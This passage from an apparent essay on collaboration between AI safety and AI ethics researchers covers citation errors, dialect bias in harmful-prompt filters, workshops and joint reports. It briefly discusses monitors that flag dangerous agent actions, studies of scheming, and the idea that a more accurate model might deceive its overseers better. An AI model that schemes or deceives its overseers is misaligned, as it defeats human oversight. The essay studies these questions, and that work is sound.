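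The same can happen with a monitor that watches an AI agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and human reviewers stop half of the flagged actions. The system as a whole stops 45%, so a paper that reports only the 90% greatly overstates the protection. Nobody can model every person and institution around a system. Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one social element along with the technical ones. In this example, the social element would be the reviewers.

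Safety researchers also fall into the portability trap. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable, 32 of which treat this mainly as a matter of safety constraints. They report that such work often takes its safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether the standards are valid or suit the system's users. They don't give a count, so we can't tell from their review how common the problem is. They cite Selbst and colleagues for the general point that AI systems have to meet social expectations, but don't mention that the portability trap describes this problem.

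### Learning from accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three problems from the 2016 safety agenda with failures of real systems. One was safe exploration, or preventing a system from doing harm while it learns. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too heavily to react in time. In both cases, people failed to use an available safety mechanism. Researchers who study whether an AI system will accept being switched off should therefore also study whether its operator would notice when to switch it off.

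Raji and Dobbe also connect scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, but this case fits less well. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy law kept patient records from the developers, who used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The main difficulty was missing data, whereas research on scalable oversight is mostly about judging work that is hard or expensive to check. Because Raji and Dobbe chose cases to fit the categories, their paper can't show how often accidents happen this way.

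Authors should go back to the original source, so a safety paper about the Uber crash should cite the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report. Raji and Dobbe state that the board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed the company's failings, which it blamed on that culture, as contributing factors.

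Kroll and colleagues build on Raji and Dobbe's paper to argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its organisation, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

### An example: filtering harmful prompts

Suppose a team trains a filter to block harmful prompts before they reach a language model, and plans to report how many harmful prompts it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. A search for "toxicity" and "dialect" leads to a 2019 paper by Maarten Sap and colleagues, "The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection". According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the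 labels. In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues found that common methods of making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English.

The team now has a reason to test dialects separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filter wrongly blocks 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts in one dialect and 90 of 1,000 in another. The pooled error rate is 6.5% (130 of 2,000), which hides that the rate for speakers of the second dialect is more than twice as high as for speakers of the first. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.9 to 7.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If only 5% of the test prompts were in the second dialect, the pooled rate would be 4.25%, and the problem would be easy to miss.

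In a recent follow-up, *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators on 23,080 prompts in five dialects. One filter blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation tool for harmful prompts was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English than in standard English. A team that measured only wrongly blocked prompts would miss this second failure, which is both unfair and a security weakness.

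Kim and colleagues also added random typos to standard prompts until the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The filters reacted differently to the typos, which suggests that they respond to dialect in particular rather than to any unusual text. The main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts. Translating these prompts back into standard English confirmed that they kept their meaning, but not that real speakers would write that way.

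The earlier work changes the experiment. The team tells its annotators the likely dialect of each prompt, as Sap and colleagues did, and asks speakers of each dialect to write some of the test prompts. It measures both kinds of error for each dialect. It can also draw training examples equally from every combination of dialect and label, which reduced the gap in Kim and colleagues' experiments. If the team uses a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) to help with the labelling, it should check that model too, because *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American Language. The team also has to decide how large a gap it will accept, a question that Raji and colleagues raised in 2020 and left open. It should decide before testing, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever gap it finds.

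### Citing a paper for the opposite of its argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter began by stating that extensive research had shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work cited in its first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

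That paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. It warns about environmental costs, biased training data and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru objected on Twitter that the letter basically said the opposite, since the paper treats claims of human-competitive intelligence as one of the harms. In a joint statement on DAIR's website, the authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they argued that its talk of powerful digital minds distracted from exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

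Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied through Reuters that citing people for a sentence implies only that they support that sentence, not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule, but the citation breaks it because the sentence attributes the risks to systems with human-competitive intelligence, a description that Bender and Gebru reject. The organisers could have written two sentences, citing "Stochastic Parrots" for the harms of large language models and other work for the risks of more capable systems. Authors easily make this mistake when they write a sentence first and look for support afterwards.

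Token citation, which means citing work to appear aware of it, is harder to spot because each citation may be accurate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers may invoke the other field's concerns as cover while leaving their methods and priorities unchanged. One test is to delete the citation and ask whether any claim, method or limitation in the paper would have to change. Some useful background references would fail this test, so failing it is only a reason to check the citation more closely. But if the filter team cited several FAccT papers in its introduction and then reported only the pooled 6.5%, it would have ignored the work it cited.

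### Whether to consider who is cited

Some scholars think authors should also pay attention to whose work they cite. The geographers Carrie Mott and Daniel Cockayne argued in 2017 that repeatedly citing the same established people reinforces their authority, and urged authors to consider whom they leave out. In 2020, Jordan Dworkin and colleagues found that neuroscience authors cited papers led by women less often than the papers' other characteristics would predict. The opposing view is that citations exist so readers can check a claim and see who made it first, and an author's identity matters for neither. Choosing sources by who wrote them may also lead to more token citations.

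The two views conflict less if authors treat searching for papers and choosing which to cite as separate tasks. Most people start a search from names they know or sort the results by citation count, and both habits favour work that is already famous. Even an author who cares only about relevance and priority should correct for this, because the first statement of an idea may be in an obscure paper. When choosing, authors should credit whoever published an idea first. If several works support a background claim equally well, the author can reasonably pick one that readers are less likely to know.

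Safety researchers may be reluctant to cite critics who reject their whole project, as Gebru and Torres do. But if such a critic published an idea first, researchers should credit the critic and mention the disagreement.

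## Working with AI ethics researchers

An author can credit a critic without speaking to them, but some research requires cooperation. For example, a safety team that wants speakers of several dialects to help design a test may need colleagues who have run such studies. Many safety researchers have reasons not to seek out such colleagues.

### Why many safety researchers stay apart

Most of the reasons safety researchers give for their field's insularity concern academic publishing in general, not AI ethics. Transformer collected several in a late 2025 article on the subject. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described the view of someone who expects AGI within two years: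 "We can't be standing around writing." Peer review also has a poor reputation in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT. Many safety researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong, a web forum where they get detailed comments quickly.

In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of AI, reported on LessWrong why safety researchers outside universities did not publish at machine learning conferences. Some said that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher in that position rarely meets anyone who would recognise an idea from the fairness literature.

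Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including safety nonprofits. The criticism comes from a publication close to the field. The article relies on interviews, so it gives a good idea of the reasons but not of how many researchers share them.

These reasons better explain why safety researchers avoid publishing at conferences than why many don't read the papers. A researcher can do a first search of a conference's proceedings in an afternoon, without the months of waiting for a decision that submitting a paper involves.

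Like ethics scholars, researchers in natural language processing feel overlooked. Transformer reports that they are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, who they say ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The article doesn't name a rediscovered method, so it is better evidence of the complaint than of the reinvention. Language processing researchers have no political quarrel with AI safety, so hostility towards ethics is probably not the main cause of the neglect. Other researchers warned in 2025 that studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago.

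Some safety researchers also feel that most of the criticism comes from well-known ethics scholars attacking AI safety, and that safety researchers are neutral or friendly in return. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists grievances on both sides. Safety researchers object that their critics call them alarmist or pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments. Ethics scholars object that people in AI safety have dismissed their concerns as a fight over status, or as "pet issues". The paper withholds some references, including the one for "pet issues", to protect individuals. Its list shows that both sides have been rude, but doesn't establish which has been ruder.

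### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the tensions between the fields: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging.

Radical confrontation means trying mainly to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that confrontation is sometimes useful, because careful criticism can expose hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts and which research deserves funding. The objections to the pause letter's use of "Stochastic Parrots" were confrontational, and they identified a real error. But confrontation often consists of hasty posts that accuse safety researchers of bad motives or dismiss ethics research as "non-technical". Such posts drive away newcomers and people with mixed views.

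People who disengage don't compare the AI safety and AI ethics agendas in their papers, and they answer hard questions by saying they would rather get on with the technical work. This saves time and prevents arguments, at least for a while. It also leaves stereotypes in place, such as the belief that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness or that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist.

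Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two groups share conferences and committees but divide the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. This keeps both groups visible and holds coalitions together. It can also encourage each group to reinvent the other's work, and problems that belong to both fields can go unexamined, such as a filter that stops fewer attacks in one dialect than in another.

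Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which researchers from both fields work together on shared problems and state their remaining disagreements openly. They might hold a structured debate, attack a model together to find its weaknesses, or design an evaluation that serves both fields. This takes more time than the alternatives, and it fails when the two sides want incompatible things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that their focus on bridging may lead them to underrate confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation or help companies look responsible. They base their case on the many problems that both fields study, but they have no data on whether joint work produces better research.

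### The Stanford workshop

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes an event on 16 and 17 November 2023 at which two Stanford centres and the MINT Lab at the Australian National University brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Shazeda Ahmed opened the event with her account of AI safety as an epistemic community, and suggested that ethics researchers could learn from how well that community organises itself.

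Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the best example of bridging. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises an incomplete measure of what someone wants keeps taking resources from whatever the measure leaves out, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad for that person. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group in which each person cares about something different. If the measure leaves one person out, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits.

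Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 60 moderators for English and 40 for Amharic, and a system assigns them to satisfy only English speakers. The system will move the 40 Amharic moderators to English as long as this helps English speakers at all. A standard argument for worrying about advanced AI thus becomes an argument for including marginalised groups. Audience members pointed out that the proof assumes independent features. If the moderators' work in one language also improved moderation in the other, Amharic speakers might not lose out.

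Two other talks covered experiments that let the public help decide how a model should behave. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a study in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and was slightly less biased on a standard test. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people. The resulting rules differed from those written by developers. Listeners doubted that such an exercise could be democratically legitimate when an AI company ran it and researchers, not participants, drafted the rules.

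None of the talks that Valenzuela and Harding describe was mainly about loss of control or deceptive models, so the workshop did more to bring ethical concerns into safety than to test the two sides' disagreement about extinction. Valenzuela and Harding do not mention any joint project that resulted. The organisers said in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* that Seth Lazar and other participants were planning further events. Harding later co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, and two of the speakers, Shalaleh Rismani and Rishi Bommasani, helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though the workshop may have had nothing to do with either publication. More than two years after the workshop, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found it unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from existing safety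 research.

### A joint conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body for both fields, has its own conference, where safety researchers who want to reach ethics scholars can publish. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study appeared in the second volume of the conference's proceedings in July 2026.

Roytburg and Miller praise the association but observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. At a conference organised this way, the two fields could easily coexist without working together. No published study appears to have examined whether the conference brings them together. A simple check would be to count the papers co-written by safety and ethics researchers, using each author's earlier publications to identify their field. The count would mean little without a comparison, such as the same figure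 for NeurIPS or FAccT.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The writers include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has worked on fairness, as well as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both warned about loss of control. Roel Dobbe and Abigail Jacobs were informal reviewers. Safety researchers could use Dobbe's work on accidents and Jacobs's work on measurement.

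In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller criticised reports of this kind for concentrating on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias and fairness. They cited the first edition, from January 2025, but it did cover bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and Deborah Raji was one of its authors.

The complaint about bias fits the second edition better, although that edition came out two months after the complaint. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out the four topics above. The complaint about existential risk still doesn't fit, because only one of the eight sections on particular risks is about loss of control. The others cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems,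 jobs and human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement broader assessments, such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and to concentrate on the questions with the least evidence. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it also means the two fields work side by side without combining their subjects. A project can include scholars from both fields without covering what both fields study. Anyone who wants a project to cover both has to negotiate its scope as well as its list of authors.

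In November 2026 Silva and Oduro pointed out how such a narrow scope can affect company policy. AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop a release. Most include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. Their research began in a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. They are severe critics of AI safety, but they specified which results would count against their argument before collecting the data, so safety researchers can check and answer the criticism.

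### Proposals for working together

Bristow and colleagues believe that most people in both fields would support working towards shared goals, though they have no survey to prove it and acknowledge that some reject the idea. They also stress that there are more than two camps, including open-source developers, security specialists and people who want faster progress. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, made the same point to NPR's audience in September. Bristow and colleagues offer five pieces of advice, which differ greatly in cost:

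- **Build institutions that cover both sets of concerns**, with a team for each. This can settle disputes about priorities, but it is expensive, and separate teams may drift into coexistence.
- **Form broad coalitions around specific requests.** Their examples include open letters calling for limits on non-consensual deepfakes and for legal protection of independent evaluators. Signing a letter is cheap, but it doesn't change anyone's research.
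- **Test disputed claims.** This costs as much as a study. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on whether extinction risk distracts the public show that it is possible, though not that the results have softened anyone's position.
- **Be a "surprising validator"**, someone who says publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. The only cost is some possible irritation among colleagues. The idea comes from research on political conflict, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI researchers.
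- **Give the public a say in how AI systems behave.** This takes time and money. The experiment that Ganguli presented is evidence that it can change a model, but only slightly.

Some ethics scholars reportedly want safety researchers to concede that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies, whether or not the risk is real. A safety researcher who agrees can say so in one sentence without weakening the case for taking the risk seriously.

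Roytburg and Miller make three proposals of their own. The first is shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attacks and treats groups fairly. Kim and colleagues' study of dialects and image filters shows that researchers can measure both with the same prompts. The main drawback is the work needed to make the test valid for both purposes. Researchers should also report the two results separately, since a combined score could hide a failure in either.

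Their second proposal is joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. This would take considerable effort from organisers and authors, and a compulsory co-author may contribute only a name. Roytburg and Miller's data show that the fields are separate, but not that new venues would bring them closer.

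A third way to work together is to exchange methods. Auditors could use interpretability tools to find the source of a bias, and safety researchers could use participatory design to decide which "human values" a model should follow. This has already begun on a small scale. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers that study bias with autoencoders, which safety researchers use to find concepts inside a model. Researchers don't need a new institution to do this, only a collaborator or the time to learn the method.

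In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call these proposals premature. They argue that "alignment" has at least three meanings, and that progress on one can set back another: doing the assigned task reliably, avoiding harm to society, and not trying to take over. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but a more accurate model might also be better at deceiving its overseers. They support this with arguments rather than measurements, but suggest experiments to test it.

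They advise researchers to do the following:

- keep policy goals separate from the scope of a technical field;
- admit differences in method, such as how much speculation each side accepts;
- state which system they want to align and with what, and submit to separate conference tracks with their own reviewers;
- use narrower terms, such as "preference alignment", for what an experiment actually measures;
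- explain the different meanings to policymakers.

Most of this would take a few sentences per paper and would prevent misunderstandings. Separate reviewers are a worse idea, at least for papers that make claims about both fields, because they would remove the people most likely to notice missing ethics research. Jha and colleagues justify the separation by citing Roytburg and Miller as having found that researchers in each field mostly cite their own field, but that study measured co-authorship, not citations. Peer reviewers at a leading conference missed the mistake, which lends some support to the safety researchers who doubt that peer review is worth the wait.

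Conferences could keep specialist reviewers and add one from the other field when a paper makes claims about both. To test whether this helps, organisers could randomly choose which of these papers get the extra reviewer, then have judges check the final versions for important omissions. If 30% of papers normally leave out an important source and the extra reviewer reduces this to 20%, the organisers would probably miss the effect with 100 papers in each group, but would have about a 90% chance of detecting it with 400.

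Without waiting for such a trial, individual researchers can approach an ethics researcher while the research question is still open and offer payment or authorship for substantial work. Someone who joins after the experiments are over can do little more than improve the list of references. Some ethics scholars will decline because they reject the goal of the research, as Bender's objection to the word "schism" might suggest.
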